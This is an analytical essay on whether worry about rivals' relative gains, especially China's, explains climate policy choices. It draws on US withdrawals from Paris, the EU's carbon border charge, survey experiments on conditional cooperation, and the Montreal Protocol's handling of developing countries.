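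The complaint that China's pledge was weaker has more merit. The American target required emissions to fall, while China's allowed them to rise for up to fifteen years. Whether that was unfair depends on the standard, since the average Chinese person then emitted less than half as much carbon dioxide as the average American. But senators who wanted equal cuts did not get them in Paris, so we can't tell from that agreement how they would have voted if they had.

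China has since strengthened its pledges. In September 2025 Xi promised that by 2035 China would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak, its first promise of an absolute cut across the whole economy. Many analysts thought the cut too small, but it is the kind of commitment that US senators had said was missing in 1997. The United States was already withdrawing from the Paris Agreement when Xi made the promise.

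### The reasons given for leaving

When Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, he said more about China than the senators had in 1997. The Chinese, he said, "can do whatever they want for 13 years. Not us." He came close to describing the agreement in terms of relative gains when he called it "less about the climate and more about other countries gaining a financial advantage".

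Much of the speech was about other things. He cited an estimate that the agreement would eliminate 2.7 million American jobs by 2025, objected to paying into a fund for poorer countries, and complained that India and even Europe could go on building coal plants. He also said he was willing to negotiate better terms. He could have lowered the American target on his own authority and stayed in, which would have removed most of the economic harm he described. Leaving did nothing to tighten China's obligations, so a president worried mainly about China's advantage would have had more reason to stay and press for a stricter Chinese pledge.

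Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in February 2021 and promised to cut emissions by 50 to 52 per cent, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's chronology. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, on the first day of his second term, telling a crowd in Washington that the United States would not "sabotage our own industries while China pollutes with impunity". The United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2025), dates the withdrawal to 27 January 2025, effective a year later.

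On 7 January 2026 Trump went further and signed a memorandum directing the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention of 1992, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The memorandum followed an order of February 2025 to find treaties "contrary to the interests of the United States", Scientific American reports. The withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). A country that leaves the convention also leaves any protocol under it, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* explains, so a future president who wanted to rejoin Paris would first have to rejoin the convention.

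The convention's treatment of China can hardly explain the American decision to leave it. The convention never gave the United States a binding emissions target, and it already distinguished between rich and developing countries when the Senate approved it in 1992. The argument about rivalry came from those who opposed leaving. David Widawsky, the director of WRI's American branch, said that leaving "gives away American advantage for nothing in return".

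American policy reversed three times between 2017 and 2026. Each reversal followed a change of president, and none followed a weakening of China's pledge, as the domestic explanation predicts. Both presidents probably worried about China but disagreed about whether cutting emissions was worth the cost. Biden kept Trump's tariffs on China and restricted its access to advanced computer chips, which makes it hard to defend the relative-gains explanation by supposing that Trump cares much more than Biden about China's standing.

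### How the European border charge works

The second test is what happens when foreign producers have to pay for their carbon, whether or not their governments accept any limits. The European Union's border carbon charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2026). According to Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM*, anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes a year of the first four groups is exempt, which should spare 90 per cent of importers while still covering 99 per cent of the emissions.

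Importers have to buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide that the charge applies to. The certificates cost the same as allowances in the EU's emissions trading system, so that foreign and European producers face the same price. EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* gives the formula, which in plainer terms is

charge = (emissions − benchmark × free share) × certificate price − carbon price already paid abroad

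The benchmark is based on the emissions of efficient European plants. European plants still receive free allowances for part of the benchmark, and this free share is 97.5 per cent in 2026. Without the adjustment, foreign mills would pay for emissions that European mills can release for free.

A foreign mill might emit 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, against a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes. In 2026 the adjustment is 1.4 × 0.975 = 1.365 tonnes, so the importer pays for the remaining 0.635. The European Commission set the first-quarter price at €75.36, the average from EU allowance auctions (*First CBAM certificate price is now available*, 2026), which makes the charge about €48. A European mill with the same emissions would receive 1.365 free allowances, buy the other 0.635, and pay about the same. If the foreign mill had already paid €20 in carbon tax at home on that tonne of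 steel, the importer would owe about €28.

The charge grows as Europe's free allowances shrink. The next table shows the increase under the schedule now in law, with the price, the benchmark and the mill's emissions held constant.

| Year of import | Free share of the benchmark | Charge on the tonne of steel |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5 per cent | €48 |
| 2028 | 90 per cent | €56 |
| 2030 | 51.5 per cent | €96 |
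| 2034 | none | €151 |

Importers without verified figures can use default values for each country and product, which are deliberately set high. According to *EU's CBAM just became much tougher* (Maimele, 2026), the Commission adds 10 per cent to them in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 30 per cent in 2028. If the default value for the steel in the example were 2 tonnes before the mark-up, the importer would pay about €63 instead of €48 in 2026, and about €101 instead of €56 in 2028. Paying an inspector to verify the mill's emissions could therefore save money even if the mill changed nothing else.

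The charge closes the price gap only for the listed goods sold inside Europe. It does not help European steelmakers when they export. It can also hurt European manufacturers who use steel, because a washing machine made abroad from untaxed steel can enter without paying the charge. The Commission has proposed that by 2028 the charge should also cover hundreds of products made from steel and aluminium, including car parts, cranes and washing machines. The charge also cannot prevent leakage through fuel prices.

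### Did closing the gap make limits easier to accept in Europe?

The border charge seems at first to have made European governments more willing to cut emissions. In 2023, in the same package of laws that created the charge, they agreed to phase out heavy industry's free allowances and to cut the emissions covered by the trading system by 62 per cent from 2005 to 2030, instead of 43 per cent. They would probably not have agreed to end free allowances without the charge, which supports the view that fear of losing competitiveness had been holding them back.

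In July 2026 the Commission proposed to weaken the agreement by continuing free allowances until 2038 instead of 2034, which would also delay the full border charge by four years (Reuters, *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry*, 2026). It also proposed a slower decline in the emissions cap during the 2030s. Italy, Poland and other governments complained that carbon pricing undermined competitiveness, while Spain warned that weaker rules would punish companies that had invested early. Governments and the European Parliament have yet to decide on the proposals.

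It is too early to call this a failure of the border charge, which has barely started. In 2026 importers owe payment on only a small part of the carbon in their steel, and European mills still receive nearly all their free allowances. Some of the complaints are about exports, which the charge doesn't protect, but others have little to do with foreign competitors. Carbon costs matter to a steelmaker with expensive gas and weak demand even if every rival pays them too, because customers may buy less steel. The European record suggests that a border charge can persuade industry to accept higher carbon prices in principle, but that industry may withdraw its support as the higher costs approach.

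### The countries that have to pay

For developing countries, the charge partly reverses the exemption they won at Berlin. Their governments need not accept any emissions target, but their steelworks pay Europe's carbon price on whatever they sell there. A Hindustan Times opinion article on the 2025 climate conference, *Why COP30's trade turn matters, despite CBAM*, argues that Europe is shifting the cost of its own transition onto poorer countries without providing the money it promised them. Maimele calculates that if the extension to steel and aluminium products goes through, the charge will cover $5.8 billion of South Africa's exports, for example, or about 30 per cent of what it sells to the EU.

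China and India divided the work of opposing the charge, with China challenging it at the World Trade Organization and India leading the opposition at the climate talks on behalf of a group that also includes Brazil, South Africa and China. Discussions at the trade body stalled, Hindustan Times reports, and at the climate talks European negotiators had insisted that the charge was a climate measure, not a trade measure. Russia brought the first formal trade dispute over the charge in May 2025.

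The United States, as an exporter, has asked the EU for leniency. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU noted American concerns about smaller businesses and promised to look for more flexibility in applying the charge. Republican senators Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina have proposed an American version, a fee on imports from countries whose factories pollute more than American ones, with no carbon price at home. Such a fee would hurt Chinese steelmakers while imposing no cost on American ones, so it is a better example of relative-gains thinking than anything in the 1997 debate.

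At the COP30 conference in Belém in November 2025, developing countries secured a formal place for trade in the climate talks. The final decision provides for three dialogues and a high-level event in 2028. Dawn's *COP30 unpacked* (2025) reports that the World Trade Organization and two other trade bodies will be invited. The decision does not oblige Europe to change any of its policies.

The dispute was sharper at COP31, in Antalya in November 2026. The first draft of the final decision expressed "serious concern" at the spread of unilateral trade measures and called on developed countries to end them before the end of 2027, according to Infobae's *La COP31 deja pendientes definiciones clave para el comercio internacional* (2026). The conference ended without adopting an overall decision, the first to do so since Copenhagen. The United States did not attend.

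Accounts differ on how much trade contributed to the deadlock at COP31. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*) that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to the trade provisions. According to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, the EU in its declaration blamed the lack of a fossil fuel commitment and the emphasis on capturing carbon. Each had a motive for its account, since the presidency had to explain a failed conference and the EU did not want to appear to be protecting a tariff. But Panama and several Pacific island states, which have no border charge to defend, also rejected the text. Fossil fuels were therefore probably the main obstacle, with trade making a compromise harder for Europe.

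### Carbon prices abroad, and the first figures

The charge gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves. If Turkey collects €20 on a tonne of steel, the importer owes Europe €20 less, so the money stays in Turkey and the steel costs no more in Germany. Rules the Commission issued in 2026 recognise schemes in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*. Only the carbon price a producer has actually paid counts, so importers get almost no deduction for a scheme that gives away nearly all its allowances.

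The list shows little about how many of these schemes the charge brought about. South Korea began emissions trading in 2015, and China had regional pilots by 2013, before the Commission proposed a border charge in 2021. In March 2025 China extended its national system from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium, all of which the European charge covers. Chinese officials had named those industries as candidates years earlier, so the extension may not have been a response to the charge. Turkey, which sells much of its steel to the EU, is the clearest case of a response. It passed the law creating its emissions trading system in July 2025, after Europe had set the date for the charge.

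The charge has produced almost no results to judge yet. Importers have owed it on goods brought in since 1 January 2026, but they cannot buy certificates until February 2027 and don't have to hand them over until 30 September of that year. After that, the penalty for a missing certificate is €100 a tonne, according to Mondaq. Only certificate prices are available so far. SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026) lists them as €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, €75.28 for the second and €82.32 for the third.

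From 2023 to 2025, before the charge began, the EU imported 156 million tonnes of covered goods, 69 per cent of it iron and steel, according to Dünya's *AB karbon faturasını artırdı* (2026). Ukraine supplied the most, with 21 million tonnes, followed by Turkey, Russia and Canada. China came fifth with 13 million, about 8 per cent of the total. China makes roughly a billion tonnes of steel a year, so even if everything it sent had been steel, these sales would have been less than half a per cent of its output over the three years. The charge will therefore do little to change how China makes most of its steel. It is also poorly suited to putting pressure on China, since most of the cost falls on other countries, several of them Europe's friends.

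### When rivals compete to make clean technology

Kyoto's critics worried about losing industries that emit carbon. Governments now also compete over industries that reduce emissions, such as solar panels and batteries, and this competition can make them do more for the climate than they otherwise would. They often compete in ways that economists dislike, such as requiring the use of local parts, which makes clean energy more expensive for buyers. China required wind farms to use 40 per cent local parts to qualify for public tenders as early as 1997, and India and France later set similar rules for solar power.

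Andres (2024), in *Industrial policy and global public goods provision*, models when both countries can gain from this kind of protection. The model has two stages and two countries, each with one firm that can make a clean product. One firm starts with lower costs, and the other can catch up only by producing in the first stage. Suppose the leader can make a solar panel for $40 and the laggard for $100. If the countries trade from the start, the laggard never begins production, and the leader can charge up to about $100 in both stages. If the laggard's government closes its market during the first stage, its buyers pay a high price to a local monopoly until the second stage. Both firms can then make panels for $40, and competition pushes the price down to that level.

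The leading country loses its profits on exports, but its own consumers pay less, and people everywhere buy more panels and burn less coal. Protection benefits both countries if the initial cost gap is large enough. If the laggard could already make panels for $45, the leader could not charge much more than that, so closing the market would achieve little. Without the climate benefit, the leading country would always prefer to keep its profits.

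Andres finds that subsidies to producers work better than closed markets. The laggard's government can subsidise its firm just enough to make the leader sell at cost, without an initial period of local monopoly. An agreement to remove barriers to trade in clean technology is therefore most likely to help if it permits such subsidies. Andres assumes that protected firms learn, which they do not always do. In Turkey, protected industries cut their costs no faster than others between 1963 and 1976. But when Napoleon's wars shut out British goods, the best-protected French regions mechanised cotton spinning sooner than others.

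Solar panels fit the theory quite well. In 2008 the ten largest makers of solar manufacturing equipment, all from Germany, the United States, Switzerland and Japan, had almost 90 per cent of the world market. Chinese industrial policy brought in new competitors, and researchers widely credit China's entry with much of the sharp fall in the price of solar power. The United States and the EU responded with duties on Chinese panels, which made solar power more expensive for their citizens. Andres's model explains the duties as a response by countries that were losing export profits.

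But China, once the laggard, now dominates the market. All ten of the largest equipment makers are Chinese, so the market no longer matches the model's second stage, in which both sides compete. Prices have stayed low because Chinese firms undercut one another, which is good for the climate. China's dominance is less welcome to governments that fear depending on it for their energy supply.

Batteries followed a similar course. In the second half of the 2010s, China in effect limited its electric-car subsidies to cars with batteries from an approved list of suppliers, which excluded the big South Korean makers. By the time it dropped the list in 2019, Chinese firms were among the world's largest battery makers. Battery packs now cost over 90 per cent less than in 2010. Cheap batteries and panels also make it easier for governments to make climate pledges. While the negotiators at Antalya were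 failing to agree, 75 countries signed up to a separate goal of having electricity supply 35 per cent of the energy consumers use by 2035.

American policy shows the limits of relying on rivalry to sustain climate measures. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which owed some of its support to worries about China, gave tax credits to companies that made batteries in the United States and to people who bought electric cars. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended the credit for car buyers but kept the one for battery makers, while denying it to firms with close ties to China.

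## Surveys and experiments on whether support depends on what rivals do

In 1997 the US Senate voted without dissent that Americans should accept limits on their emissions only if developing countries did too. Since 2002 the opinion researcher Anthony Leiserowitz and his colleagues have asked Americans whether they agree. On average over nine polls up to 2013, 80 per cent of those with an opinion wanted the United States to cut its emissions whatever other countries did. Only 9 per cent shared the Senate's position, 4 per cent wanted cuts only if other industrialised countries made them, and 7 per cent wanted no cuts at all.

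*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) compiles polls from several countries in which most people wanted climate action regardless of what other countries did. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, 79 per cent of respondents wanted to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries before the Copenhagen conference, 86 per cent wanted their country to act whether or not the other governments reached an agreement. The figure was 96 per cent in China and 73 per cent in the United States.

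People can easily be generous in such polls because they don't have to agree to a price. Tingley and Tomz checked whether people who expected action to make energy more expensive were less willing to support acting alone, and found that they were not. This only partly resolves the concern, because expecting higher bills in general is easier than accepting a specific increase.

### Matching other countries' cuts but not their failures

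Tingley and Tomz also ran an experiment with 708 Americans recruited online. They described five situations, in which most other countries' use of fossil fuels rose or fell by a large or small amount, or stayed the same. Participants said what the United States should do in each, and the researchers scored the answers from −100 for a large increase in American use to 100 for a large cut. The average score was 53 when other countries' use stayed the same. It rose to 64 when other countries made small cuts and to more than 70 when they made large ones, but it did not fall when they burned more.

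Over half the participants gave the same answer in all five situations. Another 23 per cent consistently wanted to follow other countries in either direction. Only 5 per cent consistently wanted to do the opposite, either to compensate for others' pollution or to relax once others were acting. Free riders would be in this last group, so free riding seems rare among ordinary citizens, or at least few admit to it.

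The sample leaned left, with 53 per cent Democrats and 25 per cent Republicans. The two groups responded similarly to foreign behaviour but disagreed about what the United States should do. Among Democrats, 47 per cent wanted a large American cut in every situation, compared with 19 per cent of Republicans. The domestic explanation of the American refusal predicts this pattern.

People were more willing to punish a polluting country by cutting off trade than by polluting more in response. Participants considered a country that had said it would cut its fossil fuel use and then greatly increased it. Only 3 per cent wanted the United States to respond by burning more fossil fuels itself, but 37 per cent wanted to cut off trade with the country. That rose to 51 per cent if the country had made its promise in a treaty. Participants did not have to consider what ending trade would cost them, so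 the percentages for cutting off trade are probably too high. But the contrast suggests that voters would accept a border charge more readily than the tit-for-tat pollution that some theories of cooperation rely on.

### What happens when the treaty has a price

In the summer of 2012, Bechtel and Scheve surveyed 8,500 adults in France, Germany, Britain and the United States for *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012). They showed each person four pairs of imaginary climate treaties and asked which one they preferred in each pair. The researchers set each treaty's features randomly and independently, including what it would cost the average household, how many countries would join and who would pay. This let them estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a treaty.

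| Change to the treaty | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Household cost rises from 0.5 to 1 per cent of national income | −10 |
| Household cost rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent of national income | about −25 |
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | +9 |
| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | +15 |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to +7 |
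| A medium penalty for missing targets, instead of none | −2 |
| A high penalty for missing targets, instead of none | −5 |

A cost of 1 per cent of national income came to $107 a month for an American household. In all four countries, cost mattered more than any other factor.

The rule that only rich countries pay is close to the developing-country exemption in Kyoto. People disliked it, which gives the senators some support. A rule that rich countries pay more than poor ones was about as popular as payment in proportion to emissions. People seem to have objected to poor countries paying nothing, and Senator Byrd's offer to let them start with modest commitments would have met that objection. Exempting poor countries was also less unpopular than raising costs by half a per cent of national income.

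Bechtel and Scheve also examined why people wanted more countries to take part. Raising the number of countries from 20 to 160 increased support by 20 points among people who favoured international climate action in general, but by only 9 points among people who did not. This suggests that many people wanted a broad treaty because it would do more for the climate. Fairness also mattered. Before choosing between treaties, participants played a game in which they could give part of a gift card to a stranger, who would receive double the amount. Those who gave more when the stranger gave more were almost twice as sensitive to how many countries joined a treaty.

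People who want a broad climate treaty might still accept a narrow one. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, therefore tested whether approval of a carbon tax depends on other countries taking part. In April 2019 they surveyed 2,000 adults in each of France, Germany and Britain. Half considered a tax that their own country would introduce alone, and half a tax that other major economies would introduce too. Among those given no further information, 53 per cent approved of the tax in the first case and 59 per cent in the second. The authors call the difference substantively important, and it could decide a close referendum. But the tax still had about nine tenths as much support without foreign participation as with it.

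This experiment also gives some evidence about competitiveness fears. When other major economies also had a carbon tax, people were more likely to expect environmental benefits and a fair division of costs, and less likely to expect higher energy prices, but their expectations about jobs did not consistently change. If they worried mainly about losing jobs to countries without a carbon tax, they should have worried less in this case. Perhaps they were thinking of competitors outside the major economies, or of jobs, such as coal mining, that a carbon tax threatens everywhere.

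### When other countries fail or refuse

People who prefer joint action may still react little to news that other countries are breaking their promises. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. As in Bechtel and Scheve's study, participants chose between randomly assembled treaties. They preferred treaties that more countries joined, and Americans particularly wanted China to take part. The researchers had also told some participants how coal use had changed in their own country and in others, but bad news about other countries had little effect on their choices.

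Chinese participants hardly reacted to other countries' behaviour. Americans who learned that Chinese emissions had risen became keener to include China in a treaty. Americans were also less sensitive to cost when other countries' emissions were rising than when they were falling, the opposite of what one would expect if they refused to pay while others shirked.

Support for the most popular treaty did fall by 12 points in one case, after participants read that British coal use had risen. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer consider this unimportant because support stayed above 75 per cent, but the drop is twice the 6-point effect that Bechtel and colleagues consider important. The two results measure different things, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the disagreement is partly about what counts as a large effect. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer also acknowledge that coal is an easy case, because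 people may want to burn less of it for cleaner air regardless of what other countries do.

A country's refusal to sign a climate treaty may affect public support in other countries more than its coal use does. In a survey published in 2019, researchers asked American and Chinese adults and college students whether their country should sign a climate treaty. They told some participants that the other country would sign, told others that it would not, and gave the rest no information. News of a refusal reduced support in both countries. News that China would sign increased support among American adults but not among American students. News that the United States would sign did not increase Chinese support and may have reduced it slightly, though the drop could be due to chance.

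The difference between Americans and Chinese in that survey makes sense if many Chinese people think rich countries should act first. They would then see an American signature as merely fulfilling an old obligation, and American ratification of Kyoto would not have done much to make limits on China's emissions popular in China.

Bernauer, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Unilateral or Reciprocal Climate Policy?*, tested arguments against acting alone in an experiment with 1,067 Chinese social media users. Some participants read that China could not solve the climate problem without other countries, while others read that Chinese exporters would become less competitive and jobs might disappear. Between 50 and 65 per cent of participants in each group said that China should cut its emissions regardless of what other countries did, and none of the arguments had a statistically significant effect.

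This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The study had 1,032 usable answers across nine groups, or about 115 people per group. With groups that small, it would probably have missed any change of less than about 18 percentage points in the share of supporters. The competitiveness argument did appear to reduce support. Most participants were also in their twenties and had been to university, and they may have favoured climate policy too strongly for a sentence or two to change their minds.

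*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries that tested whether conditional pledges, like Clinton's before Kyoto, persuade foreign publics. Only unconditional pledges increased support in other countries for ambitious climate policy. Conditional pledges were more useful for building support at home. If foreign publics had the same attitudes in 1997, Clinton's condition was better suited to persuading Americans than to persuading the Chinese.

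### Why people want broad treaties but tolerate failure

The two preferences are compatible because researchers measure them with different questions. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 60 would accept a climate treaty with 20 members but prefer one with 160, another 10 would accept only the larger treaty, and 30 would reject both. If they must choose between the two treaties, which differ only in membership, the first 70 will all choose the larger one. But if the treaty shrinks from 160 members to 20, only 10 voters withdraw their support. The second result shows how many people's support depends on what others do, while the first does not.

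People may also have good reasons to react differently when a country breaks a climate commitment than when it refuses to make one. Before governments sign a treaty, demanding that China join might persuade it to. After China has burned the coal, an American threat to burn more is of little use, and carrying it out would harm Americans as well. Some people feel they should do their share regardless. Others would rather use trade sanctions, which hurt the country that broke its promise and not everybody else.

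The 2019 survey, in which a refusal to sign reduced support, is harder to reconcile with the polls in which 80 per cent of Americans would act regardless. People were probably answering different questions, since the polls were about whether the United States should cut its emissions and the survey was about whether it should join a treaty. A voter can favour cuts at home and still see little point in a treaty that China will not sign.

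### Relative gains in trade

None of these studies directly tests whether people object to a rival gaining more, but researchers have tested this for trade. In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, an online experiment showed 1,733 Americans a proposal to change limits on imports. Some participants read that the United States would remove limits on Chinese goods and that people in both countries would benefit. Half of them also read that Chinese citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. This added sentence lowered average support by 0.71 points on a 0-to-6 scale. When the partner was an unnamed country, it lowered support by only 0.29 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

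Other participants considered new import limits that would benefit Americans and hurt the Chinese. Support fell by 0.57 points when participants read that Chinese losses would exceed American gains, and by 0.80 points in the version with an unnamed country. Larger foreign losses should have raised support among people who care about relative gains. Many participants explained that they did not want to make foreigners suffer. Those told about the larger losses were no more likely to mention retaliation, so fear of a Chinese response probably does not explain the result.

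The first result is the best evidence that ordinary people care about relative gains, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers did not test a policy under which Americans would gain more than the Chinese, so participants may have objected to unequal gains in general rather than to falling behind. Second, it is not certain that rivalry with China made people object more. The effects for China and for the unnamed country differed by 0.42 points, and a calculation from the published figures suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

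Earlier experiments also give mixed results. David Rousseau asked Americans about a trade agreement that would bring the United States small gains and its partner large ones. They were more willing to accept it with Canada or Russia than with China or Japan. This seems to reflect concern about particular competitors, though Japan was an ally and Russia was not. Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim kept the number of American jobs gained constant and varied what happened to jobs in the partner country. On average, this did not change support. But among people who saw trade as a contest for a fixed number of jobs, and among those who thought some groups should dominate others, support fell when the partner also gained jobs.

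Support may also depend on whether a country is rising or declining. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2024), in *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation*, ran parallel experiments in China and the United States about a possible shift of power between the two countries. Their results support the idea that citizens of a rising power are more willing to open trade with the other power than citizens of a declining one. This fits concern about relative gains, since the declining power has more to fear from helping its rival. But people in a rising power may also expect better terms because their government will have more say over the rules.

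### Paying players by rank

Laboratory experiments can show what happens when people care only about their relative position. James Andreoni's 1995 *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* described a game for groups of five. Each player received tokens and could keep them or put them into a shared account. Each token in the account paid all five players half a token, or two and a half in total. Contributing a token therefore left a player half a token worse off but made the group richer.

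Players who received their own earnings put about 44 per cent of their tokens into the account over ten rounds. When Andreoni paid them only by how their earnings ranked within the group, they put in about 13 per cent. The drop makes sense because a player who contributes a token loses only half a token in earnings but a whole token of advantage over every other player. The group also can't gain as a whole, because one player can move up the ranking only if another moves down.

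In another version, players saw their rank after each round but were still paid their own earnings. Showing the ranks roughly halved contributions, to about 23 per cent. Andreoni wanted to separate kindness from confusion, and the ranking may have helped some players see that they could earn more by free riding. But the result suggests that politicians who constantly compare their country's gains with China's could make cooperation harder, even if voters would not have made the comparison themselves.

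Andreoni made the players care about rank by paying them for it, so the game does not show how much weight governments give to rank. Kyoto was also not a contest in which only one country could do well.

### The experiment still missing from climate research

No climate experiment appears to have varied how much a named rival gains while holding the gain to the respondent's own country constant. Bechtel and colleagues came closest in a second experiment, which also included Americans. They showed people pairs of climate policies and independently varied household costs at home and in other major economies. Raising the cost at home from low to high (from $53 to $213 a month for an American household) reduced support by 17 percentage points. Higher costs abroad also reduced support, by about a third as much.

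People who wanted their country to get ahead should have welcomed those foreign costs. Instead, people responded as if they counted about a third of foreigners' losses as their own, which would make r about −1/3 in the payoff formula. They did tolerate high costs at home more when others paid more. A very high domestic cost reduced support by 25 points when foreign costs were very low and by 21 points when they were very high. People also particularly liked policies under which both sides paid the same, so they seem to have wanted equality more than an advantage over other countries.

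This does not rule out concern about China. The researchers did not name the other economies, so participants may have thought of allies. Some may also have disliked high foreign costs because their own government would come under pressure to match them. And people may resent a rival's success without wishing it harm, as participants in the trade experiment did, so their views on a rival's costs may not show how they feel about its gains.

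A better test would tell every participant that a treaty will have the same cost for American households, the same effect on American jobs and the same effect on world emissions. It would vary only whether the other country is China or Canada, and whether that country gains a little or a lot. The gain should come from something that leaves the climate and the United States unaffected, such as orders for Chinese turbines from countries that would otherwise have bought them elsewhere. If China gained by being exempt from the treaty, people might object to its emissions or free riding rather than to the gain itself.

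If support fell when China gained more but not when Canada did, people would be objecting to a rival's relative gains. If it fell equally for both, they would probably be objecting to unfairness. Researchers would need about 8,500 participants to detect a 6-percentage-point difference between the two falls. If they also varied the American gain, they could estimate r, which would be 0.2 if $10 more for China reduced support as much as $2 less for the United States. Running the same experiment in China would show whether the concern is mutual. A version in which the rival loses would show whether people want to harm it or only to keep up with it.

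### From opinion to policy

Even a perfect survey would not be enough to predict what governments will do. Three of the polls in which four fifths of Americans supported emissions cuts regardless of what other countries did date from 2008 to 2010, when Congress failed to pass a climate law. Tingley and Tomz suggest that interest groups may have blocked action, or that leaders may have been holding out for foreign concessions. How strongly people feel also matters. A miner who expects to lose his job may base his vote on climate policy, while most people who tell pollsters they want cuts will vote on other issues.

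Surveys also differ from real campaigns, because participants read one or two sentences and answer at once, without hearing from the other side. In a campaign, opponents would repeat for months that China was taking advantage of the treaty, and people often adopt the views of their party's leaders. The 80 per cent may therefore be an upper limit on support once politicians began to fight over a specific law. In China, voters cannot remove the government, although Bernauer and colleagues cite research finding that its leaders respond to public demands on the environment.

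The theory of relative gains is also about what officials fear, so a lack of concern among citizens would not show that ministers are unconcerned. A defence minister might worry about what China will do with its extra income in twenty years, which may never occur to a survey participant thinking about his electricity bill.

The surveys are more useful for testing politicians' claims that the public will not tolerate cuts unless China makes them too. A minority holds that view and could decide a close vote, but most people say they would support cuts anyway as long as the price is low. The senators of 1997 may still have believed they were speaking for their voters, because the organised groups they had heard from were far more hostile to the treaty than the people who later answered the polls.

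## How the ozone treaty dealt with the same fears

Nine years before its 1997 vote on climate, the US Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, which let developing countries use more of a harmful group of chemicals while Americans used less. Governments had concluded the treaty in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most ultraviolet light from the sun. The chemicals were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and pushed the spray out of aerosol cans. Senators had much the same grounds for complaint as in 1997, because rich countries had to act first, China and India had not joined, and a company could make CFCs in one country about as easily as in another.

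### American limits and European competitors

In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift upwards and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Other scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier. At the time, the United States used almost half the world's CFCs. American consumers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

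Most European governments did not follow the United States in restricting CFC sprays. Britain earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFCs made by Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), and European companies warned that limits would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. Europe overtook the United States as the largest source of CFCs, mostly because Americans had stopped buying the sprays, so the shift was not leakage. But American producers did face stricter rules than their main competitors.

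The American producers eventually responded by asking for limits on everybody. DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, had told the Senate in the 1970s that the ozone theory was pure speculation. In 1986 it supported an international freeze and warned that a treaty needed as many members as possible, or production would move to countries that had not signed. By then DuPont had made progress with substitutes, which would sell better if foreigners had to give up CFCs too. European officials suspected that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes and that this explained the Reagan administration's enthusiasm. Fear of a competitor's advantage was therefore present at Montreal too, though the competitors were allies and the Europeans were the ones complaining.

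In 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze on the chemicals, a prompt cut of at least half and their eventual elimination. American negotiators wanted a cut of 95 per cent and the Europeans wanted a freeze. They settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998.

### Closing the ways around the treaty

The protocol limits what each country consumes as well as what it produces, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, imports 10 and exports 30 has consumed 80. If it closes its plants and buys 80 tonnes from abroad instead, its consumption is still 80, so it is no closer to meeting its consumption limit. Under Kyoto, by contrast, a country could reduce its counted emissions by closing a steelworks and importing the steel.

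Article 4 restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993. They were then to ban imports from non-members of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A further ban would have covered goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts judged it impracticable, and members never adopted it. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

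Article 5 let developing countries postpone the cuts for ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. Americans were using more than a kilogram each. The allowance was generous, because China and India had about 1.9 billion people between them and could have used some 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world used in 1986. But a country that exceeded the limit lost the delay. After ten years, developing countries would have to begin the cuts that rich countries had already made. When governments later replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out, they set deadlines of 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones.

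Kyoto's exemption for developing countries had no ceiling and no end date. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol would probably have met the Senate's 1997 condition on developing countries as Senator Byrd read it. But Sunstein points out that even the Montreal Protocol would have failed the condition on Trent Lott's stricter reading.

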